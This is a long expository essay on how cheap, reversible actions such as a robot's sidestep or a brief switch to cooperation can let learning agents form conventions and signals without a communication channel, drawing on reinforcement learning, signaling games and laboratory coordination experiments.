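# Cheap reversible actions and the emergence of signaling among learning agents

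## Background: learning agents, conventions and signals

Agents that share an environment can influence one another through their actions, even without a built-in way to send messages. For example, suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor. They have no radio link, but each can see the other move through a camera. One robot edges to its left. The other stays put, so the first backs off, waits a moment and edges left again. On the fourth or fifth try, the second robot happens to shift to its own left, and they get past each other. If both robots learn from experience and this happens often enough, the sidestep may come to work like a turn signal, so that when one robot sidesteps, the other makes room.

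The sidestep is a *cheap reversible action*, meaning a move that uses few of an agent's resources, that others can see, and that the agent can undo before the move does it much harm. Undoing it is a *retraction*. A cheap reversible action is a *probe* when its main benefit, if any, comes from how others respond. A probe need not be intentional, so a robot that sidesteps at random can be probing too.

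Such moves may let machines on the same team coordinate when a communication link is missing, broken or too slow. They might also let competing sellers' software, which tracks rivals' prices, learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

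Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the main methods by what the agent learns. A value-based agent keeps a *value estimate* for each action in each state: the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Q-learning is a standard method of this kind. In its usual form it corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

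Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size η sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. The bracket is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the agent's previous estimate. Suppose the estimate for edging left is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. If the robot edges left, gets past and collects a reward of 1, and the encounter ends there, the estimate rises to 0.55. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters of the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward.

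An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that it had underrated another. Learners therefore need *exploration*, which means sometimes trying other actions. Under the simplest rule, *epsilon-greedy*, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. The other common rule, *softmax* or Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how evenly the agent spreads its choices.

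A softmax agent tries an action less often the worse it looks, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent that has settled on a favourite ignores how much worse the alternatives look. Murphy compares the two rules for a choice between two actions, with ε at 0.1 and τ at 1. The epsilon-greedy agent takes the worse action 5% of the time, however bad it looks. The softmax agent takes it 45% of the time when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, 12% of the time when they are 4 and 6, and practically never when they are 1 and 9.

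Under epsilon-greedy, a random action lasts only one step. The agent then usually returns to the action with the highest estimated value, which often means undoing what it has just done. Murphy counts this "dithering" among the rule's defects, but another robot with a camera in the corridor would see it as a series of small moves and retractions.

### Several learners at once

A single learner can usually treat its environment as fixed, so the same action in the same state continues to yield the same average reward. This assumption fails when several agents learn at once. Researchers call this the *moving target problem*, and Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. If one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper. But the first player is learning too, and once its policy changes,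 paper may no longer be the best action, even though the rules and the apparent situation are the same.

In the corridor, a robot may learn over a hundred encounters that edging left achieves nothing, but this may stop being true once other robots start to make room. Conversely, a robot may have learned to rely on a response that its partner is now unlearning.

The simplest way to train such agents is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. An agent trained this way can still learn to respond to a sidestep that shows up in its observations, though its response will be delayed. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that in most formulations the agents choose their actions simultaneously, so they cannot react to what another is doing in the same step. A move can therefore inform another agent only from the next step onwards, and only if it leaves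 a trace that is still visible then.

### Coordination games and conventions

The two robots face a *coordination game*, a situation in which the parties gain by matching their choices and can do so in more than one way. If getting past is worth 1 to each robot and blocking each other is worth 0, the payoffs look like this, with robot A's payoff first:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
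| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two robots do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. Once both follow the same rule, neither gains by switching alone, so each rule is a *Nash equilibrium*.

The philosopher David Lewis based an account of convention on games of this kind in 1969. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), it is still arguably the received view in philosophy. The paper uses greetings as an example. Some groups shake hands, some bow, and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as the group settles on one. Under Lewis's full definition, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), everyone must conform to a regularity, expect the others to conform, and prefer general conformity given that nearly everyone else conforms. People's preferences must be roughly alike, and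 there must be an incompatible regularity that they would have followed just as willingly. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A table of value estimates contains no beliefs about what others know, so by this standard two Q-learning robots could never have a convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge criticized the standard on other grounds. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their speech would still be conventional, because a language is arbitrary whether or not its speakers know it. Burge's view makes sense for learning agents. On this view, a *convention* is a regular pairing of moves and responses that works because everyone follows it, though another pairing would have worked as well.

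Interests need not coincide completely. Suppose the corridor is so narrow that one robot must back out to let the other through. Both prefer this to a standoff, but each does better if the other backs out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases impure coordination problems and gives the example of a dropped phone call, where each party would rather the other pay to call back. The interests of rival sellers coincide even less, since each can gain by undercutting the other. Their situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that conventions can arise even in this game if it is repeated, such as cooperating for as long as the other side does. This practice would not count as a convention on Lewis's definition, but it can on the looser one.

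### Lewis's signaling game

Lewis also described the standard model of how a signal can acquire a meaning that nobody gave it beforehand. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the smallest version, which has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players receive a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

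Two arrangements succeed every time. In the first, the sender uses signal 0 for state 0 and signal 1 for state 1, and the receiver acts accordingly. In the second, the sender swaps the signals and the receiver swaps its interpretation of them. Lewis called these *signaling systems*. Under either system, a signal raises the probability of one state from a half to one, which is one bit of information. Nothing in the signals favours one system over the other, so whichever the players reach is a convention.

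The game also has outcomes in which the signals convey nothing. Two of the sender's four fixed strategies use a different signal in each state, and the other two, called *pooling* strategies, use the same signal in both. If the sender pools, the receiver can do no better than guess and be right half the time. If the receiver also always picks the same act, the sender gains nothing by distinguishing the states, and neither player can improve the outcome alone. In traditional evolutionary models, however, large and randomly mixing populations always end up in one of the two signaling systems, as *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) notes.

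A version of this game can model the corridor. The state is whether the first robot is about to turn off through a side door or go straight on, and the two signals are a sidestep and no sidestep. An important difference is that Lewis's signals only carry information, whereas a sidestep also changes where the robot stands and may put it in someone's way.

### From cue to signal

A *dedicated channel* is a means of sending messages that has no other effect on the environment. Much of the research on how artificial agents develop communication gives them one. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) observes that most recent methods supply agents with specialised machinery for sending and receiving messages, and argues that signals carried by ordinary actions deserve study as a step towards richer communication. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*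 (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, finds that signaling through actions needs no bandwidth and suits agents that run without central control. It also finds that these signals are ambiguous, because every action also serves the task, and that they often perform worse than explicit messages.

Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, argued that a model which starts with a dedicated channel cannot explain how communication begins. Quinn quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's remark that "a signal will not be understood the first time it is made". Agents have no reason to signal until others respond, but there is nothing to respond to until some agent signals.

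Biologists distinguish cues from signals. A *cue* is behaviour that informs others although it was not selected or learned for that effect. A *signal* is behaviour that persists because of the response it produces in observers. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the example of a dog baring its teeth. A dog must bare its teeth to bite, so an opponent that noticed the teeth could flee or threaten back before the attack. Once opponents reacted this way, baring the teeth was useful without the bite, and it evolved into a threat display, a process biologists call *ritualization*. Smit separates both from *coercion*, in which the behaviour exists for its effect on another, but the other has no evolved response to it. A robot shoving its neighbour aside is an example of coercion.

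Quinn's experiment shows the same sequence in simulated wheeled robots. Pairs of robots, equipped only with short-range proximity sensors, had ten seconds to travel 25 centimetres together without colliding or drifting more than about 5 centimetres apart. One robot had to lead and the other follow, but neither had a preassigned role. Quinn evolved the robots' neural networks over 2,000 generations, and 27 of 30 runs solved the task. In the run Quinn analysed closely, the first robot to face its partner moved up close and rocked back and forth. The partner then backed away and became the leader. The rocking had begun as collision avoidance, when robots that met head-on kept advancing and retreating in a deadlock. Later, some robots began to reverse when another stayed close.

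It is less certain that the rocking is a signal in the strict sense. Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the task with different sensors and simple rules in place of neural networks, and much the same dance evolved. But they did not see the clear increase in exaggeration over time that one would expect from ritualization, and they could not say whether their robots were communicating or merely coordinating. A cue and a signal can look identical to an observer because they differ in why the behaviour persists, not necessarily in the behaviour itself.

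### The argument in four premises

Ritualization requires a behaviour that already exists for another reason. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) summarises the two conditions: the action must benefit its maker regardless of any reaction, and some reaction to it must benefit the observer. *Why is combinatorial communication rare in the natural world* (2013) concludes that a behaviour with no prior use cannot become a signal, however valuable it would be as one. Probes therefore seem unlikely to become signals this way, since by definition they bring their maker little apart from the response.

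Learning agents may have a way round the difficulty, because exploration makes them produce moves that have no use yet. If a move is also cheap and easy to take back, producing it many times does little damage. The central argument about cheap reversible actions builds on this:

1. Learning agents try cheap reversible actions often.
2. Other agents see these actions and can tell them from noise.
3. Some responses to them pay.
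4. Learning keeps the pairing of action and response.

If all four hold, a convention forms without any messages.

None of the four premises is obvious. The first depends on the exploration rule, since softmax favours moves that look cheap and epsilon-greedy does not. The second is in tension with the first, because the randomness that produces the early sidesteps also makes them hard to tell from other random movement. The third requires both agents to benefit. The responder will not learn to respond unless it gains by doing so, and the maker has no reason to keep making the move unless it gains from the response. Smit makes a similar point about animals, whose signaling systems are stable only if both sides benefit, though signals evolve in contests as well as in cooperation. The moving target problem threatens the fourth, because each half of the pairing is worth keeping only while the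 other half lasts. The following sections test each premise, starting with what makes a move cheap and reversible enough for the first to hold.

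## When a move is cheap and reversible enough to serve as a signal

A robot that edges left in the corridor and gets no response has lost something, if only a few seconds and a little battery power. The loss from an unanswered probe has three parts:

L = c + (l × d) + r

Here c is the loss from making the move, l is the loss per unit of time while the move stands, d is how long it stands, and r is the loss from undoing it. For the robot, c and r are the power it uses to edge out and back, and l × d is the progress it loses in between.

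Reversibility matters mainly because it lets an agent keep d small. If an agent cannot take a move back, d runs to the end of the encounter, and even a small l can add up to a large loss. A shopkeeper who permanently doubled every price would soon be out of business, but one who did so for half a minute would probably lose a customer at most. However, d has a minimum, because others need time to react. If the second robot takes ten seconds to respond to a sidestep, the first has to hold the sidestep for about ten seconds, or it will retract the move before the second can respond.

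### The break-even condition

Suppose another agent answers the probe with probability p, and an answered probe leaves its maker better off by G than if it had done nothing. On average the probe then returns pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

For example, if G is 20 and L is 1, probing is worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If L is 20 instead, the chance must exceed 50%. In the first case, one success makes up for twenty failures. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of L to G matters.

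G can be much larger than the benefit of one encounter. If an answer starts a convention, G also includes the time saved in every later encounter, discounted at the agent's rate.

The harder quantity is p, which is close to zero before any agent has learned to respond. At zero, no positive loss is small enough to satisfy the condition. An agent that probed only when it expected a net gain would never start, so the first probes have to come from exploration.

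### What cheapness changes for a learner

Suppose an agent can either stay put, which it values at 0, or make a probe that loses L if nobody answers. Nobody ever has, so the agent's value estimate for the probe has settled at −L. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 probes 5% of the time, whether L is 1 or 20. For a softmax agent with temperature τ, the odds of probing rather than staying put are exp(−L/τ) to 1, so they shrink exponentially as L grows. With τ at 5, it probes 45% of the time if L is 1 and 1.8% of the time if L is 20.

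The argument's first premise, that learning agents often try cheap reversible actions, is therefore more likely to hold for softmax agents than for epsilon-greedy ones. An epsilon-greedy agent with many actions to choose from may rarely try any particular one.

The loss from an unanswered probe, L, still affects what an epsilon-greedy agent learns. Suppose one probe finally gets an answer worth 20, the step size is 0.1, and the encounter ends there. If L is 1, the estimate rises from −1 to 1.1, which makes the probe the agent's highest-valued action even if the next seven attempts fail. If L is 20, the estimate rises only from −20 to −16, and the agent would need seven answers in a row to bring it above zero. So when L is small, a single lucky answer can lead the agent to probe 95% of the time instead of 5% for a while, which gives its partner far more chances to learn the response.

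### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment

Economists have studied several other ways for one party to influence another's choice, and probes resemble each of them in some respect.

The closest concept to a probe is *cheap talk*. Agranov's survey of experiments, *Communication in Games*, defines it as communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and doesn't change the players' options or payoffs. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982, in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from the sender's. The messages can still inform the receiver, but only roughly, and they convey nothing if the interests differ too much. Agranov notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the players ignore the messages. A probe differs from cheap talk because it changes its maker's payoff for as long as it stands. The difference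 is one of degree, since a probe turns into cheap talk as L approaches zero.

A *costly signal* is believable because sending it takes effort or resources. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot observe how able an applicant is, but studying takes less effort for able people. If a degree is demanding enough, only they find it worth getting, so it identifies them even if the course taught them nothing useful. If the degree were too easy, everyone would get one and it would no longer identify able applicants. A less costly probe is easier to try, which helps a convention get started, but it also reveals less about the agent making it.

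Commitment works because the agent who makes it cannot go back. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2014) describes an important form of commitment as the ability to restrict which actions one can choose later. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it shows that it will not retreat that way. An agent that makes a probe can still reverse it, and observers know this.

Some moves are hard to classify, such as hints in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Each hint uses up one of a small stock of tokens that the team shares. The player cannot take the hint back, and the team usually has to discard a card to recover a token. A hint is therefore not reversible, and how much the team gives up for it varies over the game, since the last token is worth much more than the first. The rules also provide hints expressly for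 passing information, so they are closer to a dedicated communication channel that uses up tokens.

A bluff in poker also fails the test, because the player can't take the chips back. But a driver who edges out at a junction to make another driver brake, and stops if the other keeps coming, has taken a cheap reversible action, even if the first driver never meant to pull out. The definition doesn't require a probe to be honest. Among learners, though, frequent bluffing tends to stop working. If most sidesteps were feints, making room would no longer benefit other robots, and they would unlearn it.

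Whether an offer is cheap and reversible depends on its terms. Suppose someone offers a used car for $5,000. The seller can withdraw the offer only until a buyer accepts, which makes the sale final. The offer is cheap if the seller would be content with $5,000, and expensive if the seller named a low price merely to see who was interested. Mentioning a price at which nobody can buy is cheap talk. A petrol station that raises its price for an hour and then restores it is a much clearer probe, since it loses some sales during that hour and can resume its old price whatever its rivals do.

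### Why believe a move that costs little?

In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate may be worthless even when both sides would gain from cooperating. The example was a version of the *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Aumann's payoffs were as follows, with hunter A's first:

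| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In a stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Both are better off if they hunt stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Suppose A promises to hunt stag. If A means it, A wants B to believe the promise, because A will get 9 if B hunts stag too and 0 otherwise. If A plans to hunt hare instead, A still wants B to believe it, because A will get 8 if B hunts stag and only 7 if B hunts hare. A has reason to make the same promise in both cases, so B learns nothing from it.

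The argument relies on a hare being worth either 8 or 7, depending on what the other hunter does. In the version of the game that Agranov describes, a hare is worth the same either way, so a player who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by lying. In experiments on stag hunts with symmetric payoffs, letting one player announce an intended action was highly effective at moving pairs to the better equilibrium. Announcements by both players gave less consistent results, and communication did little when only one player stood to gain from the better outcome.

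Talk can also help when players prefer different equilibria, as in the coordination game known as the battle of the sexes. In an experiment on this game by Cooper and colleagues, which Agranov reports, pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both players could send a message, and 95% when only one player could. Cheap talk evidently helps people more than Aumann's reasoning would suggest. But people come to the laboratory with a language and some habit of keeping their word, and a newly initialised Q-learning agent has neither.

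Defenders of probes can reply that a probe exposes the agent making it to a loss. Suppose the stag hunt runs continuously, payoffs accumulate over time, and both hunters are after hares. A now switches to the stag in full view of B. A earns 0 instead of 7 while waiting for B, so the switch gives B better evidence of what A will do than a statement would. If B joins in, A earns 9 by staying with the stag and 8 by going back to hares, so in this game A has no reason to lure B into the stag hunt and then desert.

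In the prisoner's dilemma the reply is weaker, because defecting against a partner who has just started to cooperate is the most profitable move until the partner reacts. Let D be what an agent gains if it probes only to exploit the answer, and suppose half of all probes get one. An exploiter will probe unless L exceeds D, and a sincere agent will probe unless L exceeds G. If D is 5 and G is 20, a probe is believable when L is 10, because only a sincere agent would make it. When L is 1, both kinds of agent would probe, so an observer can't use the probe to distinguish them. Lowering L therefore helps agents start probing but gives others less reason to trust the probe.

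The conflict is less serious if the response also risks little and can be undone. An observer that can follow for a second and then withdraw needs little evidence of good faith, because it can find out by trying and would lose only about as much as the first agent risked.

### The prisoner's dilemma at different speeds

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how people behave when both the offer and the response are this cheap. They paired students anonymously for 60-second periods of the prisoner's dilemma. Players earned points continuously at a rate that depended on both players' current choices, and each point was worth 5 cents. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points. If one player cooperated and the other defected for the full minute, the cooperator earned 0 and the defector earned x, either 14 or 18. A full minute of mutual defection earned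 each player y, either 4 or 8.

In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment, and each saw the other's switch within a twentieth of a second. A second version divided the minute into eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each one. In the one-shot version, they made a single choice for the whole minute. Each session had 32 periods, each with a new partner, and the main analysis used the last 20, when behaviour had settled. The median share of time spent in mutual cooperation was 89% in the continuous version, 25% with eight subperiods, and zero in the one-shot version.

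Under these payoffs, when both players are defecting and one starts to cooperate as a probe, that player loses y points per minute while cooperating alone. Switching loses no points, so c and r are zero. If y is 4, a one-second probe loses 4/60, or about 0.07 points. With eight subperiods, a probe has to last at least 7.5 seconds, which loses 0.5 points. The table applies the break-even condition to a probe at the start of the minute, on the favourable assumption that if the other player answers, both cooperate until the end. It also gives the median rate of mutual cooperation beside each threshold.

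| Payoffs | Continuous: chance of an answer needed | Continuous: cooperation | Eight subperiods: chance of an answer needed | Eight subperiods: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 14, y = 4 | 1% | 93.1% | 10% | 75% |
| x = 18, y = 4 | 1% | 89.0% | 10% | 50% |
| x = 14, y = 8 | 7% | 90.5% | 57% | 0% |
| x = 18, y = 8 | 7% | 81.1% | 57% | 0% |

Cooperation was common when a small chance of an answer was enough to justify a probe, and it disappeared when the chance had to be above 50%. Further sessions, with x at 18 and y at 4, varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60. Cooperation never became established with 2 or 4 subperiods, where the chance of an answer needed to break even is 67% and 22%, respectively. It rose as the subperiods became shorter, and with 60 it was close to its level in continuous time.

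The probes appear in the records of individual players. Among pairs in the continuous version that did not begin in mutual cooperation, 95% eventually reached it, and the median pair took 2.89 seconds. Typically one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later. The direct cost of starting to cooperate was nearly always below one cent.

Players also probed by defecting briefly during a cooperative spell, apparently to test whether the partner was paying attention. The median partner responded in about 0.6 seconds. When someone broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the defector switched back first in 82% of cases, and the partner made the first move towards reconciliation in another 16%. A few players used brief defections to profit at their partner's expense. One of them defected and returned many times before the partner could react, earning a fraction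 of a penny each time, until the partner defected as well.

The experiment does not isolate the cost of probing, however. Shortening the reaction time also makes defection less tempting, because the partner retaliates sooner. Friedman and Oprea built their own explanation on this second effect. In their model both players begin by cooperating, and the question is how near the end each will defect. If τ now stands for the reaction time as a fraction of the period, the model predicts a median cooperation rate of

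1 − √2 × x × τ / (10 − y)

With eight subperiods, the model gives cooperation rates of 59%, 47%, 0% and 0% for the four sets of payoffs in the table, against observed rates of 75%, 50%, 0% and 0%. Unlike the break-even condition, which does not include x, the model can explain why cooperation fell when x rose from 14 to 18. But it assumes the initial cooperation, and cheap probes could explain how players got there. The two accounts are compatible, and the data do not show how much each contributes.

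### When revising is too easy

In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, every moment counted towards the final score. *Action Revision, Information and Collusion in an Experimental Duopoly Market* (Roy, 2017) removed that feature in one version of an experiment where pairs of players acted as competing firms. They could keep revising their production targets, but only the targets in place at the end determined their profits. When the firms could not see each other's targets, they ended up at the Cournot-Nash output, the level at which neither firm gains by changing its own production alone. They competed even harder and earned less when the targets were visible.

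A target had no effect on profits until the end, so a firm lost nothing by cutting its planned output (l = 0 in the loss formula) and could reverse the cut later. The rival had no more reason to trust the cut than to trust an unsupported promise, and the firms did not use their visible plans to restrain production together.

Revision games can restore some of the risk. In these games, players prepare actions in advance, watch one another, and get chances to revise at random moments until a deadline. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) proves that players can cooperate under these rules. Because the chances come at random, a player never knows whether another will come. A prepared action is easy to change early on, but it becomes more likely to be final as the deadline approaches.

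Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested gradual commitment in the laboratory. They used the minimum-effort game, a version of the stag hunt for larger groups in which effort is costly and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses. One cautious player can make everyone else's effort pointless, and groups in earlier experiments persistently failed to coordinate on high effort. Players could communicate and commit step by step to what they said, which in theory leaves only the efficient outcome. In the experiment, this raised payoffs significantly and led to more efficient choices than several forms of nonbinding communication. In a similar theoretical result, Dutta and Ishii showed that when players can give up some of their options before playing the stag hunt, the only equilibrium outcome is the efficient one.

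An agent needs to be able to take a move back before the loss becomes serious, but if it can do so without losing anything until the decisive moment, other agents have little reason to respond. The delivery robot's sidestep meets both requirements because the robot gives up some progress for as long as it stands aside and can return at any time.

The people in these experiments also started with an understanding of the game that the robots lack. Friedman and Oprea gave their subjects written instructions and read them aloud, and the screen displayed both players' choices and earnings. A student who saw the other player switch to cooperation could recognise it as an invitation the first time it happened. A learning agent that sees a sidestep has to learn the right response from rewards alone.

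## How a convention can form without a shared language

Two agents can understand a game perfectly and still fail to coordinate if they have no common names for their actions. Suppose two robots need to meet at one of several identical charging bays. Each numbers the bays in its own way, so one robot's bay 1 may be the other's bay 3. In every round, each drives to a bay and sees where the other went. Both earn 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise.

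Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out the best strategies for repeated games of this kind, in which the players have identical interests. At first the robots have no shared way to tell the bays apart, so they can only choose at random. Once their choices have made one bay stand out, they can treat it as a *precedent*, a past choice that guides later ones.

### Why three options can be easier than two

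With two bays, the robots meet with probability one half in each round. The chance that they first meet in round n is 1/2ⁿ, so they take two rounds on average. They learn nothing useful from a failed round, because each bay has had one visitor and the two still look alike. If both robots then stay or both switch, they will miss each other again.

With three bays, the chance of meeting in the first round is only a third. But if the robots miss each other, they have visited two bays and left one untouched. Both can see which one, so they meet there in the second round. The average wait is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or 1.67 rounds, which is shorter than with two bays. With two bays, the robots still have a one in four chance of not having met after two rounds.

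Crawford and Haller also found games in which players should sometimes make a move that is inferior whatever the other player does, in the hope of setting a useful precedent. A variation on the corridor shows how this can work. Each robot can keep to either wall or wait, and the robots have no common names for the walls. They earn 1 each if they keep to opposite walls, and 0 if they block each other or both wait. If one waits while the other picks a wall, they squeeze past slowly and earn 0.4 each.

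In any single encounter, waiting earns less than picking a wall at random. If the other robot picks a wall, waiting earns 0.4 and picking at random earns 0.5 on average. If the other robot waits, waiting earns 0 and picking a wall earns 0.4. But when exactly one robot waits, the other robot's choice of wall sets a precedent. In the next encounter, that robot can pick the same wall again, and the one that waited can pick the opposite wall.

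If neither robot ever waits, the pair loses 1 point on average before it coordinates. If each waits 20% of the time until then, the average loss falls to 0.86 points. But if squeezing past earned 0.1 instead of 0.4, waiting would reduce the loss by less than 2% at best, and if it earned nothing, waiting would only increase the loss. So even fully rational players with a common goal have a reason to probe when a probe loses them few points, and that reason weakens as probes lose more.

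### Reading history in the same way

A precedent helps only if both players draw the same lesson from it. Suppose the robots have just met at one of two bays. They can keep meeting either by returning to that bay every time or by alternating between the bays. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that both plans are equally good, so a rational player has no reason to expect one over the other. If one robot stays and the other switches, they miss each other. Further meetings do not solve the problem, because any finite series of meetings is consistent with many plans that differ later on.

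The problem disappears with three bays. After the robots meet at one of them, the other two still look alike, so the robots could not agree on which one to switch to. Returning to the bay where they met is the only plan certain to work. Goyal and Janssen accept that players who look for the best joint plan will coordinate in this case. The same holds with five options if the players care little enough about the future. With two, four, or six or more options, there is always more than one best plan.

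Two players who both resolve to "do the same again" may still fail to coordinate if they describe their actions differently. Goyal and Janssen adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which one player has the words "top" and "bottom" and the other has "tottom" and "bop". "Tottom" refers to the top action until a certain date and to the bottom action afterwards. When the date passes, the players stop matching, and each can accuse the other of having changed.

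They raise a related objection to a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, who showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, will eventually predict each other correctly. The result holds only if each player's initial beliefs give some weight to what the other will in fact do. Suppose a robot is sure that its partner will switch to the left bay sooner or later, when in fact the partner will always choose the right bay. However often the robot sees its partner go right, it can go on expecting the switch in the next round, and the two may never meet. There are so many possible strategies that a player's initial beliefs are unlikely to include the true one unless both players already share an idea of which strategies are normal.

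Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions must exist before rational players can learn new ones. This is a strong objection to the view that reason alone can produce conventions, but a weaker one to the argument about learning agents. A Q-learning robot tends to repeat an action that has just earned it a reward, and if its observations leave out the previous round, it cannot deliberately alternate. The designer has in effect decided how the robot interprets history, and a second robot with the same design interprets it the same way. The objection is somewhat stronger when the two agents come from different designers.

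### How often people find the best rule

A uniquely best rule also helps little if the players don't notice it. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence that people learned optimally when the experimenters limited both the mental demands on them and the information they received. Irrelevant information and complicated tasks interfered with learning, and people did not always use the best strategy even when there was only one.

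*Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) tested whether people could spot such a solution without any history to learn from. One player picked a sector on a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. The experimenters then turned and flipped the disc at random, and a second player picked a sector without seeing the first choice. Each player earned 20 shekels if both had picked the same sector.

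The players could not rely on positions such as "top left" because of the turning and flipping. In the easier version, a single white sector lay between the black sectors. It was the only one of its kind, so two players who both looked for it were certain to match, while two who both chose black had only an even chance of matching. In the harder version, the black sectors were side by side, and the distinct sector was the white one opposite them.

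Of the 60 people who played the easier version with a partner, 23 picked the distinct sector on their first attempt, 24 picked a black one, and 13 picked one of the other white ones. In the harder version, only 4 of 30 picked the distinct sector. Some people may have missed it, and others may have seen it but doubted that their partner would. To separate these explanations, Blume and Gneezy had other participants play alone, trying to pick the same sector twice with the disc turned in between. In the easier version, 18 of 30 picked the distinct sector both times. So some of the mismatches between partners occurred because people didn't notice the distinct sector, and others probably occurred because people doubted that their partner would notice it.

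These doubts were misplaced in the easier version. Someone paired with a random member of the group would have matched 38% of the time by choosing the distinct sector and 20% of the time by choosing a black one. In the harder version, the figures were 13% and 30%, so anyone who saw the solution would have done better to ignore it.

Participants could also show what they had understood by giving something up. In another session, 100 people could choose between the disc and an alternative that paid at least as much, on average, as going for black. Of the 34 who chose the disc, 27 picked the distinct sector. In further sessions, one player could make this choice for both. Partners who were given the disc this way were also more likely to pick the distinct sector than people in the original game, apparently because they inferred that someone who turned down the alternative had seen a way to win.

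### Learning with urns

All these players reason about one another. Another line of research asks how far two agents can get in Lewis's signaling game if they merely repeat what has worked. For the smallest version, with equally likely states 1 and 2, signals A and B, and acts 1 and 2, a standard learning rule represents each agent's habits by balls in urns:

1. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2.
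2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on the ball.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball.
4. Both return their balls. If the act fits the state, they win, and each also adds a ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. If they lose, they change nothing.

At the start, the agents win half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2, so they win. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A holds one ball marked 1 and two marked 2. The next time the state is 2, they win with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 61%.

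This win also changes which signal works better in state 1. If the sender sends A in state 1, the receiver responds correctly only a third of the time, whereas B still gets the right response half the time. The sender is therefore more likely to add B balls than A balls to its urn for state 1. A chance success with one signal in one state makes the other signal more likely to succeed in the other state, so the two halves of the code develop together even though neither agent has any notion of a code.

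In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that this process reaches perfect signaling with probability 1. The share of rounds that the agents win tends to 100%, and each of the two possible codes emerges half the time. The proof follows a quantity that measures how differently the sender behaves in the two states:

Q = x₁A × x₂B − x₁B × x₂A

Here x₁A is the number of A balls in the sender's urn for state 1, as a share of all the sender's balls, and the other terms are defined the same way. Q is zero when both urns contain A and B in the same proportions, so the signals carry no information. It is 1/4 under one perfect code and −1/4 under the other. Q starts at zero, and the win described above moves it to −0.04.

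Argiento and colleagues showed that once Q is above or below zero, it moves further away on average. Random draws also keep moving the process away from zero, so it cannot settle at an uninformative point. The hardest step was proving that the process does not get stuck where one kind of ball has nearly vanished and the draws have become almost predictable. The theorem describes long-run behavior and sets no limit on how long the agents take to reach it.

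### Where urn learning goes wrong

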